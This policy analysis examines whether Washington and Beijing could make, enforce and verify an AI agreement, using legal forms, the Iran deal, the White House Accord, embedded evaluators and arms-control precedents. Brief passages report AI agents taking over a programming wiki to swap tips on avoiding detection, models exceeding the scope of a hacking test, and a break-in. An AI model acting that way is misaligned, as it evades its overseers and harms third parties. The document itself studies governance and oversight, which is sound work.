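Penalties under an AI agreement fall on governments, but private companies do most of the work the agreement would limit. A government can therefore keep only the commitments it can enforce at home, and only for as long as later leaders uphold them.

### The legal forms of an American promise

A president can commit the United States in four main ways.

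| Form | Who must agree | What it binds | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | The country, under international law; companies usually only once Congress passes a law to carry it out | By giving the notice the treaty requires |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | The country; companies too, if the approving law covers them | By giving notice, though the law stays until Congress repeals it |
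| Executive agreement | The president alone | The country; companies only where existing law already gives the president power | By giving notice |
| Political statement | The president alone | Nobody, legally | At any time |

The Constitution sets out how the United States joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from members of Congress. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. A new president can therefore leave a treaty about as easily as an executive agreement. A treaty's main protection is political, because a president who wins 67 Senate votes usually has supporters in both parties who will object if a successor withdraws. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, and the United States stayed in it until it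 expired, including through Trump's first term. Congress can also try to block a withdrawal. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that law.

Presidents may not be free to choose among these forms. Under a 1961 law, they need a treaty or an act of Congress to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". A cap on the Pentagon's training runs might well count as such a limit. A cap on commercial runs is a less clear case, even though the armed forces use commercial models.

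### What happened to the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit its nuclear programme. It gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. In return, the six powers eased sanctions. Barack Obama did not have the votes for a treaty, and the State Department described the deal as a set of political commitments.

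The American half of the exchange was easy to undo. Congress never repealed its sanctions laws, so Obama used his power to waive them for a few months at a time. Before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the nuclear limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later. The deal allowed it to enrich uranium to 3.67%, but by 2021 it was enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade.

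Chip licences work much like those waivers, since the Commerce Department issues them under existing law and can stop. If Beijing closed data centres in exchange for a promise of future licences, it would be taking the same risk Iran took. It could reduce that risk by taking each step only after chips had arrived. A treaty might not have saved the Iran deal, given how easily presidents leave treaties, but seeking 67 Senate votes would have shown Iran how little support the deal had in Washington.

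### What Washington can make developers do

To carry out an AI agreement, a U.S. president would need authority from Congress to order a company to stop training a model. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without such authority.

The strongest power Washington has used on frontier models so far is export control. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 in response to an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that came with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Washington can therefore take a model off the market within hours. But the order concerned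 foreigners' access, and an American company that trained an enormous model and let only Americans use it would not be exporting anything.

The US government can also demand information from companies. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make them report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A president could probably require such reports again and use them to give China advance notice of large runs, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. A successor could cancel the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

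Trump's executive order of 2 June lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that companies can choose whether to take part. Beijing would find it hard to rely on a voluntary procedure whose text was still secret as of September.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of frontier developers:

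- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn the measures into law.

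On 3 December the companies accepted a deadline of 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

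The accord does not limit training or capability, and any signer can stop complying. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Washington could truthfully tell Beijing that six companies had agreed to outside audits, but it could not guarantee that the companies would still allow them next year.

One of the signers, Amodei (2026), calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law that would require testing and audits and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. But a weak law could leave the government with less power than it has now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

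### Three bills, none of them law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

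The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would do the most to support an agreement with China. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developers' models, including compute. Officials could therefore probably turn a FLOP limit agreed with Beijing into an order without returning to Congress. The sponsors also want civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

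Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once. If it became law in January 2027, CAISI's limits might not start until July 2028, six months before the next president takes office. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress, whereas approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate alone.

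U.S. states have moved faster than the federal government. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. But California's reports go to a state emergency office, so federal officials running an incident channel would depend on that office to pass the reports on.

| Promise to China | Could Washington keep it under present law? |
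|---|---|
| Hold talks and pass on incidents it knows about | Yes |
| Keep people in charge of major military operations | Yes, by the president's order, which a successor can change |
| Ease chip controls | Largely, through licences, unless Congress forbids it |
| Give notice of large training runs | Probably, if the president orders companies to report them |
| Report every serious AI incident | No; no general federal rule makes companies report them |
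| Test every frontier model before release | No; companies can decline |
| Cap training runs or slow automated research | No, except in the government's own projects |
| Admit inspectors to private data centres | Only if the owners agree |

The last of these could take years, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that opened chemical companies to inspectors until October 1998, and inspections of those companies began only in 2000. The law requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry. It also lets the president turn inspectors away on national security grounds, an exception that Beijing would want to narrow.

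### What Beijing can impose, and what it may not know

China can make rules much faster. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Companies must assess the security of public-facing services that could influence opinion, and register their algorithms. Officials can also summon executives, withhold licences and remove apps from stores. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company DiDi sold shares in New York, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. Within days regulators ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app, and a year later they fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

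China's 2023 rules exempt models that a company builds but does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a secret training run or an AI system that did research inside the company that built it. Beijing would need new rules to carry out a cap, but it would not need opposition votes to pass them, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to strike them down.

DiDi's defiance suggests that companies do not always do what officials want. Local governments may not either, since a data centre brings them investment and tax revenue. In 2021 Beijing banned Bitcoin mining, which like AI needs specialised chips and a lot of power. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that summer and was back above 20% by September, apparently because miners had gone underground. From about 2013, factories in eastern China released large amounts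 of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical that the Montreal Protocol had banned. Scientists traced the gas using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and emissions fell after Beijing cracked down. China's leaders could likewise hand over a list of AI chips that they wrongly believed was complete.

Outsiders also have few ways to check what Beijing reports about its companies. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and censors control what newspapers publish. American companies face far more public scrutiny. On the day of the accord, the New York Times used internal emails to report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security, and lawyers have brought a class action over July's break-in. In December, members of Congress publicly questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China through Megaspeed. Chinese officials can follow all of this from public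 sources, while Americans have little comparable information about DeepSeek or Moonshot. If both countries accepted the same inspections, the United States would probably learn more than China would.

Xi faces no fixed date for leaving office, because China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, so Washington has less reason to fear regular changes of leader. But Chinese leaders can abandon a promise without losing a vote or a court case. In the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong, China promised Britain that the territory would keep its way of life for 50 years after the handover in 1997. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the treaty no longer had "any practical significance", and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. Britain calls the law a breach of the treaty, which China denies.

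### Keeping the terms up to date

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a FLOP limit that takes 18 months to revise will be about five times looser by the time it is revised. Negotiators would therefore want to be able to change the limit without another Senate vote.

Treaties often put the main promise in the body and the numbers in an annex that the parties can revise more easily. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries. The change binds all members after about six months, without new ratifications. Adding a chemical requires an amendment that each country ratifies separately. An expert panel reports on the science at least every four years, so the votes do not depend only on what governments say about their own industries.

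American law can make it hard to enforce limits added to a treaty after ratification. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that some decisions the Montreal Protocol's members had taken after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. A statute like the SAFE AI Act would help, because a regulator could adopt each new limit under powers Congress had already granted.

A procedure that makes limits easy to tighten can also make them easy to loosen. Two governments that found a FLOP limit inconvenient could raise it in an annex and say the agreement was still in force. One government could achieve much the same by vetoing every reduction. Drafters could prevent this by having the limit fall by two-thirds each year unless both governments agreed otherwise. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would then fall to about 10²⁵ after two years, and a veto would leave the reductions in place. But if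 algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the reductions would also restrict harmless work, and a government that could not get them changed might leave the agreement.

A law could let the president suspend limits if China cheated, but that would give the president another way to abandon them. In May 2015, two months before the Iran deal, Congress passed a law requiring the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with any agreement and that the sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had done. In October 2017 Trump refused to certify that the relief was proportionate, which was a matter of his own judgment. An AI law could instead require inspectors to find that China had cheated before the president could suspend the limits.

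Expiry dates make a first agreement easier to sign because neither side commits itself forever. New START ran for ten years, with one possible extension of up to five, which Biden and Putin used in 2021 without going back to the Senate. But a known end date also tempts each side to cheat shortly before it, and critics of the Iran deal used its expiry dates as an argument against the deal. A five-year agreement that renewed itself for another year every year would never have less than four years left unless one side gave notice. A new US president would have to give notice openly to end it, and China would have four years to prepare.

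## What AI developers can tell the negotiators

An AI agreement would limit systems that companies build in private, so negotiators would have to ask those companies what the systems can do and what a limit would cost. The companies would have reasons to slant their answers.

### What only the companies know

| What developers know | Why negotiators need it | How a developer might slant it |
|---|---|---|
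| What unreleased models can do | To avoid a limit that is already out of date | Exaggerate to impress investors, or play it down to avoid controls |
| Incidents inside the company | To decide what an incident channel should carry | Leave out anything outsiders have not noticed |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | To judge how fast a cheater's lead could grow | Publish whichever figure suits its case |
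| What a limit would cost | To tell a tolerable limit from a ruinous one | Overstate the cost of rules that hurt it more than its rivals |
| Whether a check would work in a busy data centre | To avoid promising inspections that fail | Call an unwelcome check impractical |

Companies do not volunteer all of this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that OpenAI did not disclose an episode that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap tips on avoiding detection. Outside researchers brought the episode to light. Before that, Washington could not have warned Beijing about it because Washington did not know about it either.

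The verification pilots use only a few servers. An operator with 100,000 chips knows how often chips fail, how often engineers change the software, and what customers would notice if inspectors set some chips aside. A developer that tested a network tap in one working data hall could give both governments information that the pilots can't provide.

### How the information reaches American officials

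Government testers get the most direct look and sometimes learn things the developers have missed. According to OpenAI, Britain's AISI told the company on 3 August that its models, and another laboratory's, had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test that began on 25 July. But outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also don't show how well a company watches the models it uses internally.

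Executives also brief officials in person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 July that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* adds that he wanted the government to hold the tools for doing so and to decide when to use them. But he mainly used the meetings to discuss Astra, a more powerful family of models that OpenAI had not yet released, so officials were hearing about a new danger from someone who was about to sell it. The talks did not persuade Trump, who was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety by early October.

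The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had attended two unofficial meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of officials in Washington and Beijing. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, not from competing AI companies.

In the agenda for its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic (2026) asks what international arrangements an AI crisis would require, and suggests that hotlines could run from company to state or from company to company. It also asks how to measure the speed of AI research and who should be able to slow it. It does not ask what rival governments could promise each other or how they would check that those promises were kept.

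### "Pacing the Frontier"

Staff at the American companies made their clearest appeal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz reprints their statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Besides warning about automated research, they said that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

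*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, which leaves 18 from everywhere else. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but xAI was missing. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed by the first evening.

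Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and OpenAI had helped with the wording. In its endorsement, OpenAI said AI might advance so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it.

Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement does not call for a slowdown now. It also proposes no limit, does not mention China or a treaty, and commits no company to opening its records. That vagueness let people with very different views sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the text played down the danger. A negotiator could take the statement as good evidence that many insiders expect research to accelerate, but it gives little indication of the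 terms their employers would accept.

### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
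3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Nolan reports that Amodei would start the third step with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. By November Amodei was describing the step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". That would rule out loosening the controls, the concession Chinese officials have pressed for most.

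Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise about pace. He compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and the bank cannot remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR, Amodei's example of such an evaluator, has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

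### What the first evaluators could see and say

METR published its first big report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company without taking payment, held some 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

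The main evidence was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. If a treaty had limited growth to 1.5 times the earlier rate, whether Anthropic had broken it would have depended on the calculation used. Negotiators who wanted to limit the speed of progress would have to agree on how to calculate it as well as on the limit.

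The evaluators did learn more than the public. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public sentence may have been accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

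Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. But under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British House of Commons committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the missing material could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same reason for refusing would apply even more strongly to a request from Beijing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company cannot publish, and a limit on training would depend on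 that information.

OpenAI's evaluators have had a harder time. In June METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve the published result. In September Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with METR, Apollo and two other groups. Apollo is to have six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out its terms:

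- OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The last of these would at least help a foreign government see where the gaps were. But critics quoted in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access was narrow and that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this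 a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

Beijing would have little reason to rely on evaluators whom an American company had chosen and could dismiss. It might rely on a team that both governments had approved, if the law guaranteed the team access and no company could withhold the answers to a short list of questions, such as whether any training run that quarter had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

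### Chinese developers and their channels

The Chinese government can require AI companies to provide much of what the American government has to request. Besides the testing and registration rules for public services, regulations in force since November 2025 require network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into another firm and did enough damage, Chinese officials might hear of it sooner than American officials would in a similar case. The rules might not cover an agent that escaped but harmed nobody.

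Founders also speak directly to China's leaders. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and one with Xi the next month. Outsiders rarely learn what executives say at these meetings, whereas Altman discussed his White House talks with reporters.

Chinese companies have made some public commitments. Zhipu AI joined American and European developers in signing safety commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a national industry alliance's pledge on safety testing and protecting their systems. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks and reported its tests of Chinese and foreign models. Its reports could give diplomats a common starting point, although it tests other companies' models only after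 they are finished.

Personal contact is harder. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might give away secrets. Scientists from both countries have continued to meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including in Shanghai in July 2025, but most of these scientists are academics. Employees of Chinese developers who publicly pressed their government to slow AI down would also take a much greater personal risk than the American signers did.

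Chinese companies have their own reasons to distort the facts. A firm that trains on smuggled chips will want to understate its compute, and one seeking state support may overstate its progress. Even an accurate figure can mislead. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the cost of the whole project.

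### Who gains from a warning

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and for government power to block dangerous ones. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) replied that these proposals fit Anthropic's interests closely. It argues that alarming accounts of risk advertise the company's skill in safety to investors, and that a legal testing requirement would mainly burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers because Anthropic already pays for extensive testing. It also suggests that Amodei was trying to please the Trump administration, since he wanted tighter chip controls and a ban on fully autonomous weapons that covered only domestic use.

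The point about investors has some force, because Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share sale that month, as The Decoder noted. The point about small competitors is weaker, since a compute threshold would exempt most universities and start-ups. The critics' own country would also gain if Washington ignored Amodei's advice on chips.

American critics make a related charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company is winning the race he wants to slow.

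Amodei answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype and regulatory capture, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed July's statement, says every signer he knows is sincere. They may well be, but sincere people can still overestimate a risk, especially when the rules they favour would burden them little.

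An official learns more from a warning when the company giving it would lose if it were believed. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious. A company that wants new rules would warn of it 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning raises the official's estimate only to 27%. A company that the rules would hurt would warn 50% of the time if the danger were serious and 5% of the time if it were not, so its warning raises the estimate to 71%.

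By that standard, Anthropic's admission that AI is speeding up its own research deserves more weight than its advice to restrict China's chips. The same test applies to those who play down risks. According to Willison, 235 companies supported a letter of 24 July defending open-weight models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Officials drafting a rule on releasing weights would hear opposite advice from the two companies, each in line with its own business interests.

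### What companies may not share with a rival

Even a willing developer could not simply send its findings to Beijing. Under the American export rules that shut off two of Anthropic's models in June, showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor can also count as an export. An agreement between competitors to slow down could be an illegal restraint on trade under antitrust law. But American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, which is one advantage of asking Washington for pacing.

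Chinese law is at least as strict. Companies must report newly discovered flaws in their software to the industry ministry within two days, and the same rules forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. The laws on state secrets and espionage are broad enough to make an engineer wary of discussing much else. If a Chinese developer's AI agents escaped through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the developer could tell Beijing but probably not the American companies at risk.

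Both governments would therefore have to act as go-betweens or license their companies to share certain facts, such as the network addresses involved in an incident.

### How chemical companies helped write a treaty

Negotiators also needed a wary industry's help in the 1980s, when they wanted the Chemical Weapons Convention to cover civilian factories because a plant that makes pesticides or plastics may handle ingredients for nerve gas. The companies feared that inspectors would take their formulas, but they also needed to repair their reputation. Western firms had supplied materials for Iraqi and Libyan chemical weapons, and a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984.

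The main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the US negotiators for years. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly supported a ban on chemical weapons. Companies also let governments practice inspections at their plants. Officials held a trial inspection at a West Virginia chemical plant in February 1989, and other countries held dozens of similar trials before the negotiations ended in 1992. Governments and companies learned from these trials which records inspectors needed and which parts of a plant a company could cover.

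The final treaty reflects this work. It sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them, so that inspectors concentrate on the plants that matter most. Inspectors can spend up to four days at a plant that handles chemicals on the second list, but normally only one day at a plant that handles those on the third. Hosts can shield equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty, and the inspectors' chemical analyser can run in a mode that reports only substances relevant to it. The industry also won exemptions, including one for plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives.

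The companies also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The association estimated that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year, and lobbied hard for approval. The Senate voted 74 to 26 in favour.

### Why drug companies resisted one

Between 1995 and 2001, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The American drug makers' association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits to its members' plants. It would accept inspections only where there was evidence of a breach and after a vote to approve them.

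Its members had more to fear than the chemical companies did. A single live cell can be enough to copy a microbe that a company has spent years developing, and the industry estimated that a new drug cost about $500 million. Some dangerous bacteria also live naturally in soil, so a factory that had broken no rules could test positive and lose its customers. The draft offered them nothing comparable to the export sales that chemical companies wanted to protect.

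Britain and several other countries held trial visits to biological sites, but Washington apparently held none at American drug companies, although Congress had called for them in 1999. By 2001 the draft provided for routine visits of about two days by at most four inspectors, with two weeks' notice. The Bush administration rejected it that July as too weak to catch cheats and still a threat to secrets, including those of its own biological defence work, so drug companies were not solely responsible for the rejection. Drug and biotechnology industry experts whom the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, consulted around that time thought that larger teams with more time could do useful work, and wanted proper trials.

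Inspectors can count an AI developer's chips without learning how it trains its models, and in this respect chips are like chemical plants. Weights and algorithms are more like the drug makers' microbes, since a single copy would reveal the whole secret. Companies would therefore have less reason to resist an agreement that started with chips, and they would have a reason to support it if only members could trade chips freely. The chemical companies were helping with a treaty that their government already wanted, whereas American AI developers would first have to persuade theirs. Meanwhile, they could start rehearsing inspections in their own data centres.
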